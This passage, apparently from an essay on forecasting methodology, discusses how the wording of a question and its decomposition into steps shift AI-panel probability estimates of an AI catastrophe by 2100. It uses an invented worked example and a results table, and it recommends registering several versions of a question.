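Registration shows which question the author chose, but not how the panel would have answered another reasonable one. Suppose two groups, one worried and one sceptical, want an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They first try to agree on the resolution criteria. If they can't, they register two events and report the estimates separately.

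Each group then writes a direct question and a decomposition. The sceptics list four steps that together lead to catastrophe, and the worried group lists three conditions that together are enough to avoid it. Each list ends with a question about how likely its outcome is if at least one item fails, so both totals refer to the same event even if the lists are incomplete. The groups exchange drafts and can object to any version that changes the event. The same five assessors then answer all the questions in separate conversations.

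One assessor gives the sceptics' steps 80%, 50%, 40% and 25%, which multiply to 4%. It gives catastrophe a 2% chance if the chain breaks. Its total is

$$4\% + 96\% \times 2\% = 5.9\%$$

The assessor gives the worried group's three conditions probabilities of 90%, 85% and 90%, which multiply to 68.9%. It gives a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe if any of them fails. The total chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 68.9% + 31.1% × 30%, or 78.2%, which leaves a 21.8% chance of catastrophe. The same assessor has given the same event probabilities of about 6% and about 22%.

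The organisers work out each assessor's total in this way before taking the median. The invented results are:

| Version | Lowest assessor | Median | Highest assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' direct question | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Worried group's direct question | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Sceptics' steps to catastrophe | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Worried group's conditions for avoiding it | 15% | 22% | 30% |

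Here the direct wordings differ by only 2 points, but the lists differ by 16. Someone who saw only the sceptics' list would conclude that the panel agrees on 3% to 10%, and someone who saw only the other list would conclude 15% to 30%, although the assessors and the event are the same.

The organisers publish all four rows with every assessor's answers. If a decision requires one number, they must already have registered how to calculate it, such as by taking the mean of the two direct medians, which is 11%. The range of the medians, 6% to 22%, shows how much the panel's median varied across these four versions. It is not a confidence interval, and the truth could lie outside it if both groups share a mistaken assumption. A group could also deliberately widen the range by padding its list, and the leftover question limits this effect only if the assessors answer it well.

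### Who chooses the authors?

A critic could object that this only moves the choice from the question writer to whoever selects the groups. Two moderately sceptical groups might produce a narrow, reassuring range. The organiser also decides how many versions each group may submit, and a published set of four can look more complete than it is.

The objection is correct, but outsiders can now test the choice. A reader who thinks both lists overlook something can write a fifth version, put it to the same panel and publish the result beside the others. A reader shown one question and one number can only suspect that another wording would have given a different answer. Versions added later need to be labelled as such, because their writers have seen the first results and may be aiming for a particular number.

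Extending the set also requires the panel to remain available. Jhang could not verify whether providers had changed the models behind the names used in the study. Paleka and colleagues could not run a leading forecasting system from the previous year because it depended on a news service that had changed. Open models are safer in this respect because anyone can store and run them, which was one of Andrews and Sarkar's reasons for relying on GPT-OSS-120B.

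### Several questions or one clear one

Computing costs are hardly an obstacle. The illustration has 11 separate questions, so five assessors with five runs each would need 275 calls, which would cost roughly $3 at the average price Kauk paid, about a cent per call. Even using all 241 of his models would cost only about $140. For human panels, by contrast, EFSA notes that formal elicitation takes so much time, work and money that using it for every parameter is generally neither necessary nor feasible.

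The greater burden of using several versions is on people's attention. Someone has to check that each new version describes the same event, because otherwise a real difference between events will look like an effect of wording. Readers then have to interpret several estimates, and campaigners have more numbers to quote out of context, so one careful question is better than four careless versions.

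A single question, such as whether a named hospital will report a ransomware attack next year, is usually enough when the event is easy to define and its outcome will soon be known. The organisers can learn from the score and improve the wording next time. Questions about catastrophe don't provide this feedback, so it is worth registering three or four alternatives alongside the main question. These should include at least one list written by someone who expects the opposite answer. An organiser with money left over would learn more from adding another alternative than from having another hundred models answer the main question.
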